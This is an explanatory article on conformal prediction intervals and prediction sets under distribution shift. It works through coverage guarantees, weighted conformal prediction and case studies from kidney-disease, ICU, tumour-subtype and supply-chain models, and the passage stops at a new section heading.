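# Prediction intervals under distribution shift in medicine, driving and finance

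## What a prediction interval promises and how a shift breaks the promise

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future outcome with a stated probability. A model that forecasts a diabetic patient's blood glucose might return 120 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) as its best guess, with a 90% prediction interval from 97 to 143. When the outcome is a category, such as a diagnosis, the counterpart is a prediction set, a list of labels meant to contain the true one. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) likens such a set to a doctor's differential diagnosis, the short list of conditions that remains after the doctor rules out unlikely ones. A wide interval or a long list signals that the model is uncertain.

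The measure of success is coverage, the share of cases in which the interval or set contains the true outcome. The promised share is the nominal coverage, usually written 1 − α, where α is the tolerated miss rate. Intervals with a nominal coverage of 90% undercover if they contain the outcome in only 80% of cases and overcover if they contain it in 97%.

Coverage is an average over some collection of cases, and the choice of collection matters. Marginal coverage averages over all cases. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate its weakness with a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, with 95% confidence. The doctor can meet that target while being wrong about every patient under 25, if those patients make up 4% of the practice and the ranges are right for 99%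 of the others. Conditional coverage is coverage within a given group, class or kind of case, which is closer to what a patient would assume the doctor means.

### Split conformal prediction

Classical formulas for prediction intervals assume that the errors follow a particular distribution, often the normal distribution. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and several collaborators developed from the late 1990s, needs no such assumption. Its most common form, split conformal prediction, splits the data into one set for training the model and another for setting the interval's width. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the procedure, which works as follows for a 90% target and 99 calibration patients.

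1. Train the model on one part of the data and then leave it unchanged.
2. Apply it to a calibration set, here 99 other patients whose outcomes are on record, and compute a nonconformity score for each. The simplest score is the absolute error, the distance between prediction and outcome.
3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and pick the one at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With n = 99 and α = 0.1 this is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the 90th smallest error becomes the half-width.
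4. For a new patient, report the model's prediction plus and minus that half-width.

If the 90th smallest error is 23 mg/dL, a prediction of 120 yields the interval from 97 to 143.

The proof that this works is a matter of counting ranks. Put the new patient's error, which nobody knows yet, together with the 99 calibration errors to make a list of 100. Suppose that the 100 patients are exchangeable, which means that every reordering of them has the same joint distribution. Then nothing distinguishes the new patient's place in the list, and the new error is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100. The interval contains the outcome exactly when the new error is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error, that is, when its rank in the full list is 90 or lower. The probability of that is 90 in 100. (Ties between errors can only raise it.)

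The argument does not assume that the model is good or that its errors follow a particular distribution. A bad model produces large errors on the calibration set, which make the intervals wide. But the calibration set must be separate from the training data, because a model tends to fit its training cases too closely, and errors measured on them would be too small.

The same argument works for other scores. Dividing each error by an estimate of how much outcomes vary among similar patients makes the intervals wider for patients whose outcomes vary more. For a diagnosis, the score can be the negative of the probability that the model assigned to the true label, and the prediction set then contains every label whose probability meets the resulting threshold. The guarantee is still marginal, even when the intervals vary from patient to patient and so look personal.

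The 90% coverage guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration cases, the long-run coverage of one calibrated system varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, depending on which patients were in the set. A system can therefore have long-run coverage of 87% without any distribution shift.

The coverage guarantee therefore depends entirely on exchangeability. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed list, even though they are not independent. Data are generally not exchangeable when their order or origin matters. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) tests the effect of order by predicting how much power flowed between two Australian states over two and a half years. Conformal intervals with a 90% target covered 85.2%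 of outcomes when the records were in their true order and 89.9% when the same records were randomly shuffled. Since the shuffle changed only the order, the shortfall must come from change over time. Most of it occurred in the middle of the period, when the flows were noisier, and coverage recovered afterwards.

### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used for calibration and the data encountered in use. Each case has an input, such as a patient's record, and an outcome, and it helps to ask which of the two has changed.

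Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Suppose intervals with a fixed half-width cover the outcome for 95% of routine patients and 70% of complicated ones. In a hospital where 80% of patients are routine, marginal coverage is 90%. If the model is moved to a hospital where 70% are complicated, coverage drops to 77.5%, although neither type of patient has become harder to predict. In a clinic with only routine patients, coverage would be 95%. Wang and colleagues describe this pattern for any population made of easier and harder groups, where the same threshold undercovers or overcovers depending on the mix.

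Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, while cases of each outcome look the same as before. The standard example is an epidemic that makes a disease four times as common without changing how it appears on a scan. As with patient groups, overall coverage is an average weighted by how common each diagnosis is. If the prediction sets cover 92% of healthy patients and 72% of sick ones, coverage is 90% when a tenth of patients are sick and 84% when four tenths are.

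The relation between input and outcome can change too. A new treatment can change how patients with the same record fare, and a new scanner can make the same disease look different. This kind of shift is the hardest to handle. For covariate and label shift, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that reweighting the calibration scores restores the guarantee if we know or can estimate how much more or less common each kind of input or label has become. Their theorem extends to any shift in which the new cases are of kinds that could have occurred in calibration, but we then need the ratio of new to old probability for every combination of input and outcome. Estimating that ratio requires outcomes from the new setting, which a newly deployed system does not yet have.

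Real shifts usually combine more than one type. In a second experiment, Barber and colleagues simulated election-night forecasting. They calibrated on 1,119 American counties in the Eastern time zone and predicted the change in Democratic votes between 2016 and 2020 in 1,957 counties farther west. Standard conformal intervals with a 90% target covered 74.3% of the actual changes. The western counties differed in their demographics, and quite possibly also in how demographics related to the vote.

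### How far coverage can fall

Once calibration has fixed the threshold, coverage in a new setting is the share of new scores that lie at or below it. This gives a simple bound. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any one event, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. "The score is at or below the threshold" is one such event. For a new case that is independent of the calibration set, therefore,

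coverage in use ≥ (1 − α) − (total variation distance between calibration scores and new scores).

Barber and colleagues prove a more general version that also allows cases to depend on one another. It measures the distance between the whole list of errors and the same list after swapping the new case with a calibration case, averaged over the calibration cases. They also state a version for independent cases that uses the raw data. This version carries a factor of two and is usually much looser, because a medical record has hundreds of features and two hospitals may differ on many that have no bearing on the model's errors.

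Suppose the absolute errors of the glucose model follow an exponential distribution with mean 10 mg/dL, and the calibration set is large enough to estimate its percentiles accurately. The probability that an error exceeds t is then e^(−t/10), and setting this to 0.1 gives a half-width of 10 × ln 10 = 23.0 mg/dL. If the patients change and the mean error doubles to 20, the probability that an error stays within 23.0 falls to 1 − e^(−23.0/20), or 68%. The miss rate more than triples, from 10% to 32%. The interval is still the prediction plus or minus 23.0 and is still labeled 90%, but 90% coverage now requires a half-width of 46.1. The total variation distance between the two error distributions is 0.25, so the bound allows coverage as low as 65%, slightly below the actual 68%.

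The distance can be computed in this example because both distributions are specified. In practice, computing it requires the errors in the new setting, and therefore the true outcomes, which may arrive months later or never. Anyone with enough of those outcomes could measure coverage directly and would have little use for the bound. Comparing only the inputs of the two settings doesn't require outcomes, but it is an unreliable substitute, since inputs can change a lot without affecting the errors, and errors can double while the inputs look the same. Barber and colleagues point out that intervals cover too little when outcomes grow noisier and too much when they grow less noisy, and that without further assumptions nobody can tell in advance which to expect. If the mean error in the example had halved, the same interval would have covered 99%. Barber and colleagues leave open whether the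 available data could be used to tell that the gap is likely to be large. Some designers instead assume a maximum distance and widen the intervals to match, an approach that comes up again with vehicle forecasts.

Prediction sets can behave worse than intervals of fixed width, because they may shrink as coverage falls. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, calibrated a classifier of handwritten digits to 80% coverage, then altered the appearance of the test images and added noise. Coverage was 72% with mild noise, 37% with stronger noise and 24% at the strongest level they report. Over that range, the average set shrank from 0.73 labels to 0.41. The average can be below one because a set is empty when no digit clears the threshold. An operator could treat an empty set as a warning, but someone who watches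 only the average size and takes small sets as a sign of confidence would mistake the decline for an improvement.

### Why no method can promise coverage to each individual

In the example of the doctor and the patients under 25, demanding 90% coverage for every individual, given everything in that individual's record, would not produce useful intervals unless the method assumed something about the distribution. Barber and colleagues restate a result by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that, without such an assumption, a method with this guarantee must return intervals of infinite expected length at almost every point where the inputs vary continuously.

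The reason is that when age, weight and laboratory values are continuous, no earlier patient had exactly the new patient's combination of values. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the data whether outcomes at that combination differ greatly from outcomes for similar patients. The analyst can assume that similar patients have similar outcomes, but this is an assumption about the distribution, and the guarantee then holds only as far as the assumption does.

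A weaker requirement is 90% coverage for every group that makes up at least a given share of patients, such as a tenth. One crude way to meet it is to raise marginal coverage to 99%. The intervals then miss at most 1% of all patients, so even if every miss fell in one group of a tenth, that group would still have 90% coverage. Barber and colleagues proved in 2019 that no method can do essentially better for arbitrary groups. In the exponential example, this raises the half-width from 23.0 to 46.1. For groups of one in a hundred, marginal coverage must be 99.9%, which raises the half-width to 69.1. A calibration set of 99 patients is too small for this, because step 3 would require the 100th smallest of 99 errors, which makes the half-width infinite. Useful guarantees are possible if the designer chooses a limited family of groups in advance, such as age bands or sets of patients who are close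 to one another by some measure of similarity.

The same result limits what any method can do about shift. Angelopoulos and colleagues observe that coverage for each individual would imply coverage under every covariate shift, since any new mix of patients would consist of people whose intervals already had 90% coverage. Conversely, a method that was robust to all covariate shifts would have to cover even a rare type of patient, because a shift could leave a hospital with only patients of that type.

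Medical writing on conformal prediction often misses these limits. Jessica Hullman lists four misreadings in a statistics blog post, *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*. The first is that the method gives individualised uncertainty. Hullman's example is a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that presented conformal prediction as a source of "personalized measures of uncertainty". The method uses a patient's data to build the prediction set, but the set's guarantee holds only on average over patients.

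The nonconformity score compares a candidate label with the model's own output. Some papers wrongly describe it as a measure of how unusual a new patient is, which would let it detect a shift. If a model assigns 98% probability to a wrong diagnosis for a patient unlike any in its training data, that diagnosis gets a very good score, and the prediction set may well contain only that diagnosis. It is also a misreading to treat the newer methods for handling shift as free of assumptions. In Hullman's account, even the least demanding of them requires the user to choose the class of shifts it should withstand.

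Some variants of conformal prediction guarantee coverage for each class or for groups chosen beforehand. Sceptics therefore go too far when they dismiss the whole approach because plain split conformal prediction can fail under shift or within subgroups. But these variants need enough calibration cases in every group, and hospitals often have too few for the groups that matter most.

### The costs of undercoverage and overcoverage

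Coverage that is too low and coverage that is too high are both calibration errors, but they have different consequences when a decision uses the interval as a safety margin. Suppose that nurses act when the lower end of a 90% prediction interval for glucose falls below 70 mg/dL. The model predicts 100, the interval runs from 77 to 123, and nobody acts. If errors are equally likely in either direction and the mean error is 10, the chance that the true value is below 70 is 2.5%. If the mean error doubles but the interval stays the same, the chance rises to 11% and still nobody acts. An interval with actual 90% coverage would now run from 54 to 146, so a nurse would act.

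The misses also become larger. In the exponential case, errors that exceed the half-width do so by an average of 10 mg/dL before the shift and 20 mg/dL after it. Because there are also about three times as many misses, the average shortfall per patient grows roughly sixfold.

The asymmetry can be quantified by assigning a penalty of 1 to each unit of unnecessary half-width and 9 to each unit by which an error exceeds the half-width. The half-width with the lowest average penalty is then exactly the 90th percentile of the errors, so choosing a 90% target amounts to judging that a shortfall is nine times as bad as an equal excess. If the errors double and the half-width stays at 23.0, the average penalty per patient is about 20 higher than with a recalibrated interval. If the errors halve instead, it is about 7 higher. For a collision or a bank failure, a ratio of nine to one is surely too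 low, and a higher ratio, with its correspondingly higher target, widens the gap between the two cases.

Undercoverage is also harder to notice than excessive width. Users can see how wide an interval is, but they discover a miss only when someone compares the interval with the eventual outcome.

Overcoverage still makes an interval less useful, and at the extreme, a range from zero to infinity never misses but is worthless. Intervals that are too wide send nurses to patients who are well, stop cars for pedestrians who were never going to cross, and tie up capital that a bank could lend. Siahkali and colleagues report results that show the size of this effect for prediction sets. On a task with 100 kinds of object and mildly altered images, their repair method reached 93% coverage against a target of 80%, with an average of 15.2 labels per set. A threshold calibrated on correctly labelled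 images from the new setting gave 80% coverage with 5.8 labels. With the extra 13 points of coverage, the list that a person would have to check was about 2.6 times as long.

### Eight business tasks before and after July 2020

Developers usually check coverage on held-out validation data before they release a system. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) shows how little this check can reveal. The study used eight tasks from one collection of supply-chain records, each involving the prediction of a field such as the payment terms or the shipping point. For each task, Lee trained 50 models, differing only in random seed, on records from before February 2020. Lee used half of the records from February to July 2020 to calibrate prediction sets with a 90% coverage target and the other half to validate coverage, then tested coverage on records from after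 July 2020, deeper into the COVID-19 pandemic. The table gives average coverage and the drop in coverage in a comparison run that used only records from 2018 and 2019.

| Field to predict | Possible labels | Validation coverage | Coverage after July 2020 | Drop in the 2018–2019 run (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% | 2.0 |
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% | 0.0 |
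| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% | 0.5 |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% | 1.5 |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% | 1.8 |
| Delivery terms, per item | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% | 0.6 |
| Delivery terms, per order | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% | 1.2 |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 |

Validation coverage was near or above the target for seven tasks and somewhat below it for the sales group. Later coverage ranged from 12% to almost 100%. Payment terms looked like the best-calibrated task in validation, with 90.8% coverage, but its coverage fell the most. Among the 50 models for a given task, those with higher validation coverage did not have higher coverage later.

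This is mostly to be expected, because the validation records came from the same months as the calibration records. The two sets were therefore nearly exchangeable, and by the rank argument coverage should be close to the target. Such a check can catch a programming error or a calibration set that is too small, but it can't show whether the intervals will cover records from another period.

In the comparison run, coverage held from the first half of 2019 to the second, which supports the view that an unusual event caused the collapse. The comparison is imperfect because its training period was different, and one collection of records cannot show how often such failures occur. Coverage also varied widely between models. For the shipping point, the average was 72.7% but the median was 89.9%, so whether a system kept its coverage could depend on the random seed.

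Lee traces the worst failures to models that relied heavily on one unstable feature. For the shipping condition and the sales group, that feature was the sales document number, and only about 2% of the document numbers in the training and test records appeared in both. Document numbers were presumably just as new in the 2019 run, where coverage held, so their novelty can hardly be the whole explanation. In all three tasks where coverage collapsed, the predicted probabilities became more concentrated on a few labels after July 2020, so anyone monitoring the models' confidence would have seen it rise while the prediction sets missed most of the outcomes.

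Standard statistical tests for shift did not help identify the tasks at risk of losing coverage. They detected a shift in all eight, including the sales office, where coverage did not change, and the size of the signal had almost no relation to the loss of coverage (a rank correlation of at most 0.19). The share of a model's predictions that depended on its most important feature was a much better indicator, with a correlation of 0.83 across the eight tasks, although it worked poorly for random forests and neural networks. A reader who commented on Hullman's post had a similar experience with drift measures on health insurance claims, where "everything drifts all the time", but reported that prediction intervals for individual claim costs had kept their coverage through the pandemic. This is an anecdote from one data set, but it is consistent with the table, where some tasks kept their coverage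 despite a large shift.

Lee also tried an online method that adjusts the threshold as outcomes arrive. It raised coverage by 48 to 72 percentage points on the three tasks where coverage had collapsed. For the sales group, the method's prediction sets contained 74% to 89% of the 459 possible labels.

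## A kidney-disease model applied to intensive-care patients

When a medical model is used at another hospital, both the patients and the record-keeping can differ. In 2026, researchers tested an extreme case of this with five standard classifiers for chronic kidney disease: logistic regression, a random forest, XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees), a support-vector machine and naive Bayes.

The training data came from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Chronic Kidney Disease* (2015), a public dataset of 400 patient records collected at a hospital over about two months. Of these patients, 250 had the disease. The dataset has 24 variables, including blood pressure, blood tests, urine tests and appetite. The researchers added split conformal prediction with a 90% target to their models and tested them on 61 held-out patients. They then applied the models to 97 patients, 23 of whom had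 kidney disease, from a sample of MIMIC-IV, a database of records from a Boston hospital.

| Measure | Held-out kidney patients | Intensive-care sample |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 61 | 97 |
| Share with kidney disease | about 62.5% | 23.7% |
| Ranking accuracy (AUROC) | 1.00 | 0.48 to 0.58 |
| Calibration error after recalibration | 0.000 to 0.022 | 0.68 to 0.76 |
| Coverage, 90% target | about 97% | 21% to 25% |

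AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Coverage on the held-out patients was typically about 97%, but the lowest reported figure was 80%.

### Single labels that were mostly wrong

With two possible labels, a prediction set can contain both, one or neither. A doctor who sees both labels knows that the prediction is uncertain. In the intensive-care sample, logistic regression gave every patient a single label, and naive Bayes did so for 99%. When every set has one label, coverage is the share of correct labels, so coverage of 24% means that about three in four patients received a wrong diagnosis with no indication of uncertainty. Labelling every patient healthy would have been correct for 76%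 of them.

The model seems to have labelled all 97 patients as having kidney disease. That would make it right for 23 of them, or 23.7%, which is almost exactly the coverage observed. If it also gave each patient a probability of disease near 100%, its calibration error would be about 0.76, the top of the reported range.

The calibration step could not correct this overconfidence because the original data were too easy to classify. With the usual score for diagnoses, the prediction set includes a label only if its probability is about as high as the model gave to the true labels of most calibration patients. If the model separates those patients almost perfectly, this threshold is close to one. The two labels' probabilities add up to one, so both cannot reach the threshold, and the only possible sign of doubt is an empty set.

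XGBoost's output gave some sign of uncertainty, since only 47% of the intensive-care patients received a single label. Sets with both labels always contain the true one, so coverage of at most 25% means that at most 25% of patients received both labels and at least 28% received an empty set. A hospital could have noticed this without knowing any diagnoses, but with logistic regression it would have seen nothing unusual.

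The researchers suggest using a fall in coverage as a warning of distribution shift, but a hospital that relied on the model for its diagnoses could not measure coverage, because it would have no true diagnoses to compare with the model's predictions.

### How far apart the two populations were

The researchers say the lower prevalence of kidney disease is the most direct cause of the poor calibration, but it can explain very little of the lost coverage. Coverage of 97% on 61 patients means two misses. Even if both were among the 23 or so healthy patients, the prediction sets covered 91% of healthy patients and all the sick ones. At the prevalence of the intensive-care sample, those rates would still give overall coverage of about 93%. The models' input data must therefore have differed between the two samples even for patients with the same diagnosis.

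One reason is that seven of the 24 variables were missing from the new records, including the specific gravity of urine, bacteria in urine, appetite and swelling of the feet. The researchers filled each gap with the median or most common value from the kidney dataset, so every intensive-care patient had the same value for that variable. Specific gravity was probably an important loss. In *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification*, Yang and Zhao (2026) removed one variable at a time from a model of the same dataset. Removing specific gravity reduced accuracy most, although the effect was within the variation between test runs.

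Variables with the same name may also mean different things. Albumin in the kidney dataset is a grade from 0 to 5. Hospital laboratories often report albumin in blood, which is about 4 grams per decilitre in a healthy adult. If that number were entered as the grade, a healthy patient would appear to have a severe abnormality.

The perfect score on the kidney dataset was a poor measure of the models' ability. Yang and Zhao kept test records strictly out of model development and still reached 98.7% accuracy, so careless data handling does not explain the high scores. The dataset includes tests very close to the diagnosis, and accuracy fell to 89% without the kidney, urine and blood variables. Models given only information about which fields were blank still reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88. That pattern reflects how one hospital kept its records, and there is no reason to expect it to hold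 in Boston.

Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction*, found the same weakness across 19 studies. Studies with serious leakage, mainly from predicting the disease with the same tests that define it, reported an average accuracy of 95.5%, compared with 80.2% for studies without leakage. The two groups used different data, so leakage may not explain the whole gap.

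The sample of 97 patients is small, but chance cannot explain coverage of 24%, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 33%. The test is still a poor estimate of how a kidney model would perform in practice. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) released the sample of 100 patients, *MIMIC-IV Clinical Database Demo*, for workshops and to help researchers decide whether the full database suits their study. A hospital would also be unlikely to adopt a model if it didn't record almost a third of the model's inputs. Established equations for the risk of kidney failure have reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 in outside populations where doctors had measured the inputs. The experiment shows that prediction sets can fail badly while looking certain, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

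### Reweighting the calibration cases

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduced weighted conformal prediction, the standard way to correct for covariate shift. If a kind of patient is three times as common in the new hospital as in the old one, the method counts each calibration patient of that kind three times as much.

1. For each calibration case, compute the weight w, the probability of its input in the new population divided by its probability in the old one.
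2. Compute the same weight for the new case. Its score is unknown, so treat it as infinite.
3. Divide every weight by the total, including the weight of the new case, so that the shares add up to one.
4. Sort the scores and add up the shares from the smallest score upwards. The threshold is the first score at which the sum reaches 1 − α.

Suppose ten calibration cases have scores from 1 to 10 and the coverage target is 80%. Without weights, each of these cases and the new case counts for one eleventh of the total. Since 0.8 × 11 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9, the threshold is the ninth-lowest score, 9.

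Now suppose that the new case and the cases with scores from 6 to 10 are of a kind that has become more common, so each has weight 3, while the cases with scores from 1 to 5 each have weight 1. The weights total 5 + 15 + 3 = 23, and the threshold is the lowest score at which their running sum reaches 0.8 × 23 = 18.4. The running sum is 5 at score 5, 17 at score 9 and 20 at score 10, so the threshold rises from 9 to 10. The interval widens because the harder cases now count for more.

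Restoring the guarantee reduces precision, because a few heavily weighted cases now dominate the calculation. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of cases is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the ten calibration cases, this is 20² / 50 = 8.

In practice, the weights are unknown, so Tibshirani and colleagues estimate them by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of coming from the new population, the input's weight is proportional to p / (1 − p). The main advantage of this method is that it requires records from the new hospital but no diagnoses.

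They tested it on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, choosing test cases so that two of the five inputs shifted. Ordinary intervals with a 90% target covered 82.2% of outcomes. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated weights. The test was favourable because there were few inputs and the shift was designed to leave the relation between input and outcome unchanged. Simulations in *Weighted Conformal Prediction for Survival Analysis under Covariate Shift* (2025) also showed a substantial gain in coverage when only the inputs shifted.

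### The 2023 proposal to move models without new labels

Tuwani and Beam (2023), in *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, proposed using a method that needs no new diagnoses to decide whether a model from one hospital is safe to use in another. They trained models at individual American intensive-care units and applied them to others, with a 90% target. The three tasks were predicting death, identifying eight conditions and predicting the remaining length of stay.

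| Task | Missed the target, unweighted | Missed the target, weighted | Average width, unweighted | Average width, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 63% | 5% | 1.31 | 1.64 |
| Eight conditions | 78% | 27% | 4.85 | 6.81 |
| Remaining stay | 60% | 10% | 7.9 | 33.97 |

The first two columns of percentages give the share of evaluations in which coverage fell below 90%. Width is the average size of the prediction set or, for length of stay, the average width of the interval in days.

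Weighting greatly reduced the failures, which Tuwani and Beam took as support for their view that covariate shift was the main difference between hospitals. The failures may also have fallen because the intervals and label sets were so wide. Three quarters of the patients in the database left intensive care within 2.9 days, so an interval 34 days wide covers almost any stay, whatever kind of shift has occurred. For death, the sets contained an average of 1.64 of the two possible labels, so most patients must have received both. Tuwani and Beam regard such wide sets as a useful signal to abstain, and acknowledge that their results may not carry over to changes in disease frequency or in the relation between input and outcome.

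### Four procedures on pancreatic tumours

Yasar, Yagin and colleagues (2026) provide a milder test than the kidney experiment in *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*. They trained a classifier on gene activity in 140 pancreatic tumours and applied it to 150 tumours from another collection. The classifier distinguishes two subtypes, classical and basal-like, that differ in prognosis and response to chemotherapy. It transferred well by the usual measure, with an AUROC of 0.96 in the first collection and 0.94 in the second.

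The study compared ordinary split conformal prediction, its weighted version, CV+ and conformal risk control. CV+ reuses the training data in rotation, so it needs no separate calibration set. Conformal risk control sets one probability cut-off for both subtypes to limit the expected miss rate.

| Procedure | Coverage, 95% target | Coverage, 90% target | Coverage, 80% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 84.7% | 84.7% | 84.7% |
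| Weighted | 84.7% | 84.7% | 82.0% |
| CV+ | 78.0% | 76.0% | 70.7% |
| Conformal risk control | 85.3% | 84.7% | 84.7% |

At the 95% target, all four methods fell short by 10 to 17 points, and weighting made no difference. Yasar and colleagues attribute the common ceiling of about 85% to the shift between the two collections. But the split method's coverage did not change when the target rose from 80% to 95%. It gave a single label to all but one of the 150 tumours, so its coverage was essentially the classifier's accuracy. As with the kidney models, the sets failed to include the second label when the prediction should have been uncertain.

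Part of the problem was the small calibration set, which had 21 tumours, only nine of them in the smaller class. Yasar and colleagues set a separate threshold for each subtype, but nine cases are too few for the usual rank rule to meet a 95% target without putting that subtype's label in every prediction set. They instead used the plain 95th percentile of the calibration scores, which omits the allowance for the new case. Conformal risk control included this allowance and still covered only 85.3%. Even without a shift, about 4% of calibration sets with 21 cases would give long-run coverage that low by chance.

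When Yasar and colleagues enlarged the calibration set to 70 tumours, coverage at the 95% target rose to 93.3%, with 20% of tumours left without a single label. That coverage is within sampling error of the target for 150 tumours, but coverage at the 90% target was only 82.0%. They conclude that shift was the main cause of the shortfall. The results do point to a shift, but the small size of the original calibration set seems to have caused much of the shortfall at 95%.

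The weights also had little to correct, since a classifier could barely tell the two collections apart by the genes that define the subtypes (AUROC 0.58). The labels are a more likely source of trouble, because the labelling rule compares each tumour with the others in its own collection. The same tumour could therefore be classical in one collection and basal-like in the other. Tumours in the second collection were also closer to the boundary between the subtypes. Recalibration with labelled tumours from the second collection raised coverage to 98.4% against a 95% target, but 61% of cases did not get exactly one label.

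### What weights cannot repair

Weights depend only on inputs, so they don't change when the relation between input and label changes. In the example with ten scores, suppose that every error also doubles at the new hospital. The inputs are the same as before, so the weights and the threshold of 10 stay the same. But the cases that used to have scores from 6 to 10 now have scores from 12 to 20. These cases make up three quarters of the new population, so coverage falls to 25%.

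When two populations barely overlap, even correct weights can give a useless result. If the new case in the example had a weight above 5, its share of the total would exceed 20%, which is the whole tolerated miss rate. The weights of the calibration scores would then add up to less than 80%, so the threshold would be infinite. *Uncertainty Quantification for Topological Treatment Effects* (2026) describes the same problem in predicting the effects of treatments. One remedy there is to limit the guarantee to a population in which both treatments are reasonably likely, but the guarantee then applies to different patients. The patient populations of the hospitals in Tuwani and Beam's study also had little overlap, which helps to explain the wide intervals. A classifier could tell the hospitals' patients apart with an average AUROC of 0.94.

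The loss of precision depends on how many new patients have large weights. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives the example of a subgroup that grows from 0.05% of the old population to about 1% of the new one, so its members have a weight of 21. In a worst-case calculation, 1,000 calibration cases would be equivalent to only 48. Pournaderi proves that for a 95% target, the loss depends on the average weight among the 5% of new cases with the largest weights. That average is 5.2 here, so the 1,000 cases are equivalent to about 190.

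Estimating the weights adds a further risk because the guarantee then depends on their accuracy, as *KMM-CP* (2026) makes explicit. Pournaderi cites a bound by Lei and Candès that limits the loss of coverage to half the average absolute error in the weights, once they are scaled to average one over the old population. In the example, the scaled weights are 0.5 and 1.5. An analyst who mistakenly set them all to one would have an average error of 0.5 and could lose up to 25 percentage points of coverage.

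Large errors are most likely where the old population has few cases to learn from. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) constructs a shift whose total variation distance stays stable while the largest true weight grows without limit. At realistic sample sizes, the learned weights can be badly wrong and coverage falls. Analysts often cap the weights to keep the threshold from jumping, but capped weights no longer describe the new population exactly. Yasar and colleagues capped theirs at the 95th percentile. Tibshirani and colleagues limited the probabilities from one of their classifiers because some had reached exactly one, which makes the weight infinite.

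The kidney models would have had all three problems. The link between recorded values and diagnosis had probably changed, the seven filled-in variables alone would make it easy to tell which group most records came from, and 97 patients is a small sample for estimating weights over 24 variables. With uncapped weights, many intensive-care patients would probably have received an infinite threshold and therefore both labels. Both labels together don't help with a diagnosis, but the doctor would have known not to rely on the model. A tight cap on the weights could have brought back the confident single labels.

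## Intensive-care and seizure models across hospitals and patients

The kidney models lost most of their coverage at once, and anyone with a few dozen confirmed diagnoses could have detected it. A failure is harder to detect when overall coverage stays on target but coverage for some patients falls below it. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and Shi) gives an example from GOSSIS, a dataset of intensive-care stays from many hospitals. Standard conformal prediction with a 90% target covered 90% of all patients but only 82% of a subgroup with few missing measurements.

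The models in the study use data from a patient's first day in intensive care to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. You, Ou and colleagues (2026) describe the data in a longer version of the study, which has the same title and uses 106,488 patient records from 82 American hospitals.

If a fifth of the patients belong to the subgroup, 92% coverage among the rest is enough to bring the average to 90%, so someone who checked the larger group separately would find coverage only slightly above 90%.

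### Why hospitals record different measurements

A blank field can mean that the patient did not seem to need the test, that the hospital does not routinely run it, or that the result never reached the database. *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data* states that intensive-care units order laboratory tests as needed rather than on a standard schedule. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning* reports that albumin was missing for 42% of ventilated patients in the Boston database MIMIC-IV and 99% in eICU, the multi-hospital database from which the GOSSIS records come.

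Some differences between hospitals' data have nothing to do with patients. *Characteristics of hospital differences in missing of clinical laboratory test results* (Komamine, Fujimura and colleagues, 2021) compared ten Japanese hospitals in one group. Among patients starting a statin, the share with no recent result for one liver enzyme ranged from 7.4% to 44.4%. Each hospital can customise the bundles of tests its doctors order. One hospital often bundled this enzyme with two other liver tests, while another did not, and the second hospital's missing rates for the three tests differed by up to 39 percentage points.

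Mikkelsen (2026), in *Data Stream and Hospital-Level Variation in Intensive Care Unit Vital-Sign Record Density*, measured how often nurses in the eICU hospitals charted heart rate during the first day. After excluding eight hospitals with implausibly few entries, Mikkelsen found that differences between hospitals accounted for 35% of the variation and differences between units within a hospital for 4%. Some of the variation between hospitals may still reflect incomplete data transfer instead of charting habits.

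Missing data can also indicate how sick a patient is. Doctors order more tests when they are worried, and Mikkelsen cites earlier work showing that patients with complete records tend to be sicker. This may be why coverage was low among patients with few missing values, since survival is harder to predict for very sick patients than for stable ones.

In *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues proved that marginal coverage holds for almost any method of filling in missing values, but that coverage still varies with the pattern of missing values and tends to fall short for some patterns.

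### Separating the effect of pooling from the effect of shift

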